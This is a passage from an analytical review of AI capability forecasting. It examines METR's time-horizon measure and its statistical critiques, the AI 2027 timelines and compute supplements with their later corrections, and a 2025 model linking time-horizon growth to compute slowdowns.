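METR next gave the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks a "messiness" score from 0 to 16, with one point for each feature such as a changing environment, a limited resource or no way to check an answer. Each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. Yet models improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is good evidence only about mildly messy tasks, because the average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. METR would give writing a good research paper a score between 9 and 15.

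The last comparison used a handful of issues from METR's own code repository. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the maintainers, who knew the code. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and no model completed it in about 30 attempts. The sample is tiny, but the result affects how to interpret time horizons. A one-hour task on METR's scale takes a capable newcomer an hour, but might take someone who knows the project 3 to 12 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, a factor of 5 to 18 equals roughly 16 to 29 months of progress.

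All three checks support the measured growth rate of time horizons more than the measured lengths. They give little reason to think that progress is slower on more realistic work, but they suggest that models at any given date can do less of that work than their horizons imply.

### Compute in the appendix

The main analysis uses only release dates, so it does not assume or test that compute caused the growth in time horizons. An appendix lists compute among several factors that could change the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues note that the training compute of the most impressive language models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, doubling every 6 to 10 months, and that o1 and o3 had begun to use more compute at inference. They doubted that developers could increase compute by many more orders of magnitude within five years. They expected this limit to slow the growth of time horizons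 "somewhat", with better algorithms partly compensating, but did not estimate how much longer each doubling would take.

Two other factors could speed up growth in time horizons. Reinforcement learning on long sequences of actions might explain the faster growth since 2024, though it could also be a one-time gain. Once horizons reach tens of hours, AI systems might automate much of AI research and so speed up the trend. The appendix also includes a logical argument that growth must at some point be faster than exponential if AI ever becomes able to do every task a human expert can, whatever its length. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

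### Why longer tasks fail more often

It isn't obvious that length should matter so much. A 16-hour task might be just two 8-hour tasks in a row, so a model that can do 8-hour tasks might be expected to do the 16-hour one too.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed an answer from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, an agent has to get every step right, and its chance of failing is the same for each minute of human work. This chance is called the hazard rate. Success then falls in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

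p = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, the 50% time horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace, because halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

The formula has no β to adjust, so it predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or 3.1 times shorter. METR found that it was 4 to 6 times shorter across the models it tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a factor of 4, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. Part of the excess came from METR's statistics. METR's *Impact of modelling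 assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a correction to the method, found that a term in the original fit had made all the curves too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons.

A model that follows the constant-hazard rule should be better at short tasks and much worse at long ones than METR's curve implies. The table below gives the predictions for the example model with a 60-minute horizon. The last column uses a Weibull curve, p = 2^(−(t/h)^k), where a k below 1 means the hazard rate falls during the task. Here k is 0.70, which gives the same 12-minute 80% horizon.

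| Task length | METR's logistic curve | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 93% | 97% | 92% |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% | 5% |

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Hamilton found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports a k of about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for humans. People therefore succeed more often than AI on very long tasks even when their 50% horizons are equal, possibly because they are better at noticing and repairing their earlier mistakes.

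A mix of tasks with different hazard rates can also produce this curve, as Ord had mentioned in a footnote the year before. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on each task, but the rate is high on some tasks and low on others. As tasks get longer, its average success rate falls quickly at first, because it fails the harder tasks, and then slowly, because most of its remaining successes are on the easier ones. The average then looks like a falling hazard, even though the hazard is constant within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such a mix can produce any logistic curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's gap of 4 to 6 times is in that range, so it is not evidence against a constant hazard within each task.

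Zhao also used METR's repeated runs to test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the chance that two runs both succeed at one length equals the chance that a single run succeeds at a matching length twice as long. If the hazard falls during a task, the matching length should be more than double. No model's results clearly showed this. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the matching length was less than double, which would mean that the hazard rises during a task or that difficulty grows faster than human time. In the second release, this result no longer appeared for tasks that people had actually timed. The test assumes that runs are independent and that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty, which the data can't confirm. AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked it.

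*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested the effect of length more directly, by varying the length of the same kind of task over 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell geometrically with length, as expected under a constant hazard. In the other eight, it stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. It is therefore reasonable to explain the effect of length as a chain of steps that can each go wrong, but this explanation is not precise enough to predict how often a model will finish a task many times longer than its horizon.

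Estimates of time horizons at high reliability are just as uncertain. Ord notes that Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than the logistic curve does.

### Why forecasters adopted the measure

Forecasters already had plenty of benchmark scores, but scores are hard to extrapolate. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because a small increase in score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. Models also solve most of a benchmark within a couple of years, and researchers then have to start a new one with its own units.

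Measuring tasks in hours of human work avoids several of these problems. Anyone who has had a job knows roughly what a day's work is. The scale covers both GPT-2, which could do little more than pick a file name, and models that can do research coding that would take a person hours. Forecasters can also use it to set a threshold in advance. METR chose one month partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. A forecaster would still need something like Aschenbrenner's comparison with schoolchildren to connect a compute threshold to a job.

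The chart spread well beyond forecasting. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) mentions that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, and that Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped draw attention to climate change.

Equal steps on METR's scale of task length may not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficulty for AI rises with human time, without assuming the relationship in advance, using the 228 tasks in METR's updated suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human timings may be partly responsible. METR found from recordings that its testers spent between 25% and 75% of their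 time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Much of the increase from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes to o1's 39 minutes fell within the range where difficulty hardly rose. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially, but a doubling in 2023 may have represented less progress than a doubling in 2025.

### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

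*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay that drew a reply from one of METR's researchers, doubts that difficulty can be measured in hours. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen needed about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but the essay argues that it makes no sense to call the second achievement three-fifths as hard. It also doubts that a "time horizon" could describe what set Isaac Newton apart from other people.

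One of METR's experiments supports this doubt. Researchers scrambled the file names in a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had referred to an "AR report", and o1 tended to search for that exact phrase, find nothing and guess. With a vaguer question, it searched more widely.

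In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, one of the paper's main authors acknowledges that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between fields. The author also reports that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, the price of a job (a fair proxy for the hours it takes) did not predict whether a model could do it, and still doesn't know why.

Defenders of the measure answer that it doesn't need a theory. One commenter on the essay compared the trend to scaling laws, which also hold although no one has derived them from first principles. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. Models also tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, so something other than human time affects how hard a task is for them. The relationship is strong enough to track progress on similar software tasks,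 but it gives little support for extending a horizon to scientific discovery or the other feats that worry the essay's author.

### Do the tasks flatter AI?

The essay's more serious objection is that tests are limited to problems a program can grade. Someone must already know what a solution to such a problem looks like, and these problems tend to be easier than open ones. They are also the easiest for developers to train their models on. Test scores would then overstate what AI can do elsewhere, and progress on the tests might predict the arrival of transformative AI no better than early canoeing records would have predicted the date of the Moon landing.

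METR agrees about the training. Developers can turn anything a computer can grade into practice material for reinforcement learning, so a test would have to be more realistic than the laboratories' own training tasks to avoid overestimating real-world performance. METR says such a test is hard to build. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, published the same month, argues that METR should have led with its results on the tasks that better represent real engineering work, and that doing so would have reduced the original graph's impact.

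METR responds that performance was lower on the messier tasks but followed the same trend. The essay called these checks narrow for a measure meant to predict when AI will transform the world. Both are right, but about different forecasts. METR's limited evidence suggests a steady gap between test tasks and real work, which would delay every milestone by a fixed time. But the tasks that matter most for the later milestones are messier than any in the suite, and nobody had measured the trend on those.

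### How precise are the horizons?

METR's task-length estimates for individual models are not very precise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the note says it is unclear whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that with intervals this wide, the test can't separate models that plainly differ in ability. METR replies that the errors for different models are correlated, so comparisons are somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest, but it also says there is little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead.

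*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that determined the horizons of the best models in 2025. One or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably, and since METR had published the topics, a developer could train on similar problems, even by accident. A reader replied that this criticism applies only to the newest points on the chart, not to the six years of earlier points or to similar trends in other data. That reply is sound for the long-run slope but weaker for claims about a recent acceleration, which depend on the newest points. METR adds that the lengths of most of the longer tasks were estimated rather than timed with humans, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

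The 80% horizons are even less certain. METR reads them off the same two-parameter curve instead of measuring them separately, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at hard tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claimed that they were about ten times too long, because METR had ignored how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. His model put the latest system's 80% horizon at around 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. METR's researchers replied that a curve fitted to all the tasks of a given length already reflects the hard ones, and Moss withdrew part of his explanation. A statistician working with METR had built a model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Reasonable methods can therefore produce 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 20. To measure horizons at 99% reliability, METR says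 it would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, more than the whole suite contains.

Reliability matters when drawing conclusions about jobs from a time horizon, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better. METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often may need more help each time.

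### How far can the line be extended?

Moss also fitted four growth curves to METR's newer data. They fit about equally well but produced different forecasts. Steady exponential growth gave a one-month horizon in September 2028, and a curve that bends upwards gave November 2027. Another curve levelled off and almost never reached one month. A METR researcher pointed out that some of these curves would fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2, but when Moss added the older models, the fits were still too close to choose between.

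If the trend is extended far enough, it becomes unclear what a time horizon means. People usually do months-long projects with colleagues and a manager, and METR's tasks involve neither. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal supervision, or could do the whole job alone. Its tests can't answer that question. The note's author still stands behind two narrower claims, that the long-run doubling time on software and research tasks is six to seven months, and that a straight-line extrapolation reaches a one-month horizon in about 2030.

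## AI 2027 (April 2025): a scenario that used both measures

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a few weeks after METR's study. The scenario describes, month by month, how a leading AI company builds superintelligent AI before the end of 2027. The turning point comes in March 2027, when the company develops a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. From then on AI systems speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows within months.

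Two of the technical supplements published with the story use the measures compared here. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. Eli Lifland is the project's forecaster, and Nikola Jurkovic was a part-time intern at METR. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected how many chips the company would have and what it could do with them.

| Question in the story | Main basis for the answer |
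|---|---|
| When does the superhuman coder arrive? | Task length, plus judgement about what METR's tests leave out |
| How large are the training runs, and how many copies of an AI can the company run? | Compute |
| How much does a superhuman coder speed up research? | The forecasters' own estimates |

The scenario's date for the superhuman coder, 2027, is earlier than the forecasters' medians. Adjusted for factors outside their models, Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. The models did show 2027 as one of the most likely single years, but that is a weaker claim than saying the superhuman coder would probably arrive by then.

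### Extending METR's trend

Lifland and Jurkovic defined the superhuman coder partly in terms of compute. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers. Each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. The AI has to implement experiments but not choose which ones are worth running.

The simpler model, time horizon extension, starts from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and estimates how long AI will take to reach the horizon a superhuman coder needs. The ranges below are 80% intervals, and a year means 2,000 working hours.

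| Parameter | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
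| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of unreleased models over public ones (subtracted) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

A program draws a value for each uncertain parameter, works out the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The doubling time of 4.5 months is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months, its 3.5 months for 2024 onwards, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified.

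Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month tasks in real companies would be enough. He raised the figure to 10 years because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and feedback, and because METR timed capable newcomers, who work more slowly than the best engineers on familiar code. His upper limit of 1,200 years allows for the possibility that these differences are enormous. Jurkovic reasoned toward a lower figure. METR's human testers had a measured horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform people at much of the work well before its own horizon reached years.

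### Constant and shrinking doublings

The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80, yet their results look much alike. The arithmetic shows why. If the starting horizon is H₀ and the target is H, the number of doublings is

n = log₂(H / H₀)

With a constant doubling time T, the wait is nT. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the waits form a geometric series:

wait = T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

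Starting from 15 minutes, these are the waits in months before the model makes any allowance for AI speeding up research:

| Target 80% horizon | Doublings | Constant, 7 months | Constant, 4.5 months | Shrinking, starting at 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | 9.4 | 66 | 42 | 28 |
| 1.5 months (250 hours; Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 70 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours; Lifland) | 16.3 | 114 | 73 | 37 |
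| Any length at all | No limit | Never | Never | 45 |

Counting from April 2025, shortening the doubling time from 7 to 4.5 months moves the one-month horizon from October 2030 to October 2028, which is 24 months earlier. Letting each successive doubling take less time moves it to August 2027, another 14 months earlier. For the ten-year horizon, the same two changes make the date 41 and then another 36 months earlier.

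Lifland's requirement takes 28 months longer to reach than Jurkovic's if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, but only 8 months longer if each doubling is shorter than the last. From the sixteenth doubling on, each takes less than a month, so raising the target from ten years to a hundred adds little time. The total time for all the doublings approaches but never exceeds 45 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite horizon.

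Lifland and Jurkovic justified the shrinking doublings with the intuition that, for a person, going from one-month to two-month projects is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a founder who builds a company over twenty years. He programs, raises money and hires people, and he uses a few general skills for planning, learning and recovering from mistakes, but he has no special twenty-year ability. Once an AI has those general skills, longer projects should require few new ones.

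### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

Lifland put significantly more weight on a second model, which starts from RE-Bench, the set of day-long AI research tasks in METR's suite. It estimates when an AI will roughly match the best human score on five of those tasks, then adds the time needed to cross the gaps between such tests and the real job. The first gap is task length, which took 18 months in Lifland's median estimate. The others are large codebases (3 months), work without outside feedback (6), several interacting projects (1.4), the special skills of a frontier laboratory (1.7), cost and speed (6.9) and anything overlooked (5.5). These others add up to 24.5 months, so even in this model task length accounts for more than 40% of the time needed to cross the gaps. Nobody had data on most of the gaps, and FutureSearch's guesses for those other than task length add up to 62 months, about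 three years more than Lifland's. This explains much of the difference between their model medians, which were 2032 for FutureSearch and 2028 for Lifland.

### Where compute enters

Compute is already present in both models, although neither extrapolates FLOP. The waits in the table above are months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms supplied half of that progress and growing compute supplied the other half:

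rate of progress = (algorithmic rate + compute rate) / 2

Both rates equal 1 at the 2024 pace. AI assistance raises only the algorithmic rate. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, that rate reaches 8.5 in Lifland's central estimate and 5.5 in Jurkovic's. The compute rate stays at 1 because more AI programmers don't produce more chips. With Lifland's figure, overall progress at that point is 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

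From 2029 the compute rate drops to 0.5, because Lifland and Jurkovic doubted that developers could keep raising their spending so quickly. They also expected the number of human researchers to grow more slowly from about 2028. Without help from AI, each calendar month would then bring half a month of progress, and a doubling that used to take 4.5 months would take 9. AI assistance makes up for part of the slowdown. If it would otherwise have doubled the algorithmic rate, the model's formula gives an overall rate of about 0.86.

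This slowdown is one reason the forecasts peak where they do. If a simulation hasn't produced a superhuman coder by 2029, its progress slows, which spreads the remaining arrival dates over many years. Lifland cited the expected slowdown when a critic asked why the most likely year stayed near 2027 under very different starting assumptions. The authors later said that their "2024-months" served the same purpose as effective compute. Their extrapolation of task length therefore treats it as a function of compute and algorithms, with a very simple assumption about compute.

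Dean treated compute in much more detail. He measured it in H100-equivalents, each the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. He estimated that the world had about 10 million of them in March 2025 and would have 100 million by December 2027. Each year, he expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient and factories to produce 1.65 times as much chip area. The main limits on production were advanced packaging, which connects processors to memory, and the supply of fast memory.

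He also expected the leading AI companies to take a growing share of the total. With OpenAI as his example of the leader, its use would go from about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to around 20 million three years later:

2.25 (world total) × 1.5 (company's share) ≈ 3.4x a year

That is about 0.53 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or a doubling every 6.8 months. It is close to the 0.5 OOMs a year that Aschenbrenner assumed for training compute, but it covers all of the company's computing, not just training. Dean expected training runs to use only about a fifth of the total by 2027, with research experiments using 35% and generating synthetic training data using 20%.

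AI 2027 also includes a compute count for the company's training of an early version of its model Agent-2, which uses about 10^28 FLOP in late 2026. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so the increase is roughly 2.7 OOMs in under four years, or about 5x a year. Aschenbrenner had projected 2 to 3 OOMs of extra physical compute by the end of 2027, so the two forecasts largely agree on compute.

Compute then determines how large the AI workforce can be. Dean projects that at the end of 2027 the company has about a million copies of a superintelligent AI running at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its compute. A time horizon can't supply this number because it measures only what one system can do. Dean warned that only his sections on chip production and chip ownership are fairly independent of the story. His figures for training runs, research use and the AI workforce assume the story's rapid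 progress, so they can't count as evidence for it.

The two supplements also differ somewhat on the slowdown. Dean expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to reduce growth in chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year after 2027. If chips kept improving at the same pace, growth in total compute would fall from about 2.2x to 1.7x a year. This slowdown is earlier and milder than the one in the timelines forecast.

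### The critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the timelines models and their code. Its central target was the 45-month limit. In the version with shrinking doublings, the date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage:

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The starting horizon doesn't appear in this formula. If AI in 2025 could do only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter than the real one, reaching 10 years would take 52 doublings instead of 16. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, this would take more than 19 years instead of 6. If each doubling took less time than the last, it would take 44.8 months instead of 37. A reader who ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond horizon found that the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

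The critic also asked what could physically cause such growth near the end. With the model's central values, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Compute and data would hardly change in that time, and this part of the model leaves out any help from AIs doing research. The 10% rate was a judgement with no uncertainty attached, although it is one of the most important numbers in the model. METR's data were not enough to determine the rate either. The critic fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each, and both matched the past about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

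Lifland replied to the nanosecond example in December 2025, arguing that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. The doubling time depends on what AI models can already do, he argued, so much weaker models would also improve more slowly. If the forecasting model's own rule is run backwards, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling. This is a fair defence against the absurd case, but it also means that the forecast depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks as AI models improve, which nobody has measured.

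He gave two arguments for the shrinkage itself, and said he should have assigned it a probability above 45%. The first is METR's point that exponential growth can never reach an infinite horizon, which an AI that can do human tasks of every length would have. The second is that long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over between long tasks better than specialised knowledge does.

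A forecaster can't tell from either argument when the acceleration begins, and the date of the superhuman coder depends heavily on that. Lifland guessed, from his experience of programming, that the acceleration would become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. He accepted that the formula was too aggressive at shorter horizons. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months until models reach a one-week horizon (40 hours) and only then begins to shrink, they take 42 months instead of 28 to reach a one-month horizon, and 60 instead of 37 to reach a ten-year horizon. Even if both arguments for acceleration are right, this delay removes most of the time that acceleration saves in the original model.

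Past data give only weak support for acceleration. METR's fit put GPT-3's 80% horizon at about two seconds. If the horizon was 15 minutes in February 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months implies that it was two seconds in late 2021, while the series of shrinking doubling times implies mid-2019. GPT-3 was released in 2020, between those dates. Lifland also doubted that a two-second horizon meant very much.

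Another complaint was about a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which members of the project had used to argue that new METR results supported their prediction. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve rather than plotting the output of either model. Each doubling was supposed to take 15% less time than the one before, but a coding error gave the curve the wrong shape. He apologised and replaced the graph. He also pointed out that the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new results would have looked more favourable to the forecast if compared with the real model. Still, readers who checked the data against the original curve thought they were testing the forecast when they were not.

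### Revisions and the pace so far

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, after comments from another critic. The median date for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Of the 18-month change in the time horizon model, 13 months came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. He also made the probability of shrinking doubling times increase with the length of the horizon. A new schedule for compute growth did not change the median in the time horizon model and added two months in the other. The forecasts were so much more sensitive to assumptions about research and the shape of the trend than to this change in the compute projection.

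In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note about a bug that the June critique had helped to expose. It affected the multiplier for AI assistance, which was supposed to rise gradually from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the superhuman coder. If f is the fraction of the distance covered, the code and the intended formula were:

code: 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^f

intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^f

At the halfway point, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06, while the intended formula gives 1.87. Extended back to 2022, the code gave about 0.6, which would mean AI tools had made researchers slower. With Lifland's central values and a constant doubling time, the 73 months of progress needed for a ten-year horizon take about 38 calendar months under the faulty formula and 48 under the correct one, ignoring the slowdowns late in the decade. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error made the median about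 nine months earlier.

Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the time horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. He considered a revision of this size normal in a young field and still thought the model was better than unaided intuition. Both points are reasonable, but the median moved by more than two years in eight months with almost no new data, so the model can't support a claim about a particular year.

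The same reply includes an early check on the pace. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. That is 0.8 of a doubling in five and a half months, or a doubling time of about seven months, so horizons grew at roughly two-thirds of the assumed speed. Measured from 1 April, the simulation's starting date, the doubling time is about 5.3 months. (The reply gives about four, apparently because the calculation is a month short.) Seven months and 5.3 months are both slower than the central assumption of 4.5 but well inside the range of 2.5 to 9. One model is too little evidence to judge a trend, but by the end of 2025 the authors gave the story's timetable a lower probability than they had at publication, and Lifland noted that he had so far been right to place his overall median later than his models' median.

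### Did METR's graph cause the 2027 date?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has said that METR's graph "wasn't causally relevant to our timelines". A reader had asked in the spring of 2025 why the project drew an accelerating curve through METR's points when a straight line would have put the scenario's events years later. Kokotajlo answered that he and his colleagues had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published the graph.

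Other evidence fits his account. Lifland trusted the second model more, and he has said that its RE-Bench part was left over from a version that predated METR's paper. That paper also came out only weeks before AI 2027, which left very little time to build a detailed scenario around the new result.

The AI Futures Project gives a slightly different account. It says that the time horizon model peaked around 2027, that some other methods did too, and that "we named the scenario 'AI 2027'", which makes the date sound like a result of the modelling. The two accounts are compatible if the modelling confirmed a date that the authors already found plausible, but in that case the modelling is weaker evidence than an independent calculation would have been. Forecasters who choose the required horizon, the doubling time and the rate of shrinkage by judgement have many ways to arrive at the year they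 expect, even if they try not to. Lifland admitted that he had probably done this to some extent unintentionally.

The models later led forecasters to revise their estimates, mostly towards later dates. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, in significant part because of the timelines work. Lifland's estimate first moved earlier and then, after the May revision, somewhat later.

AI 2027 therefore used task length to defend its date in public, not to choose it. Readers could understand the measure and compare the forecast with new models as they appeared. It also gave critics something specific to dispute, and within two months they had found errors that moved the forecast by years.

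## Deriving task length from compute: the 2025 slowdown study

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI progress would slow from 2029 as compute grew more slowly, but they chose the size of the effect by judgement. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to derive it in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Becker works at METR and co-wrote its original time-horizon study. The paper concludes that growth in time horizons slows in the same proportion as growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, horizons do too.

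### From two equations to one rule

Let Y be the 50% time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of training compute. The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

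dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more quickly as algorithms improve. This β is unrelated to the slope of METR's success curve. The equation has no term for researchers, whether human or AI.

Now write g for a quantity's growth rate, the yearly change in its logarithm. Differentiating the logarithm of the first equation gives

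g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The two growth rates add because A and C are multiplied together.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments outgrow the difficulty of finding ideas, this ratio rises and algorithms improve faster, which makes further ideas harder to find. The ratio settles when its top and bottom grow equally fast:

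g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress gets halfway to this steady rate within months, because compute is growing so quickly. They also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's research compute, R = E + C, so that both grow at the rate g_R. Substituting gives

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must also have been constant. This makes F a power law, Y ∝ (AC)^γ, and the coefficient of g_R is then a constant, c. In OpenAI's data, horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1.

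If compute growth halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. Going from o3's 110 minutes to one month of work (167 hours, or 10,020 minutes) takes log₂(10,020 / 110) = 6.5 doublings, or about 46 months at the old rate and 91 at the new one. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, the one-month horizon moves from early 2029 to late 2032.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, plotting log horizon against log compute should give a straight line for any group of models that share the same algorithms, with the same slope for every group. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

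Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. After they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The points level off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error, and the R² rose to 0.949.

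The estimated slope γ is about 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much compute. This explains the earlier observation that effective compute had doubled about twice for each doubling of task length. The slope also fits OpenAI's trends reasonably well. With Ho and Whitfill's earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, the formula gives c = 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89.

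Two families are a small sample, and one of them is Llama 3.1, whose results Ho, Denain and colleagues had already found suspicious. Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

The test also covers only the first equation. It holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress slows when a company has less compute for experiments. With λ/β at 0.95, nearly half of all horizon growth depends on this untested link between compute and algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by only about a quarter. The doubling time would be 9.4 months instead of 14, and reaching the one-month horizon would take 61 months instead of 91. Lifland and Jurkovic's formula, which averages the two rates, gives almost the same answer.

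Whitfill and colleagues also used the slope to estimate that algorithmic progress is about 3.5x a year. They note that this is close to the 2.7x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for pre-training. But the 95% interval is about 1.9x to 37x, so the result is compatible with most published estimates, including those several times higher.

### Why later milestones slip further

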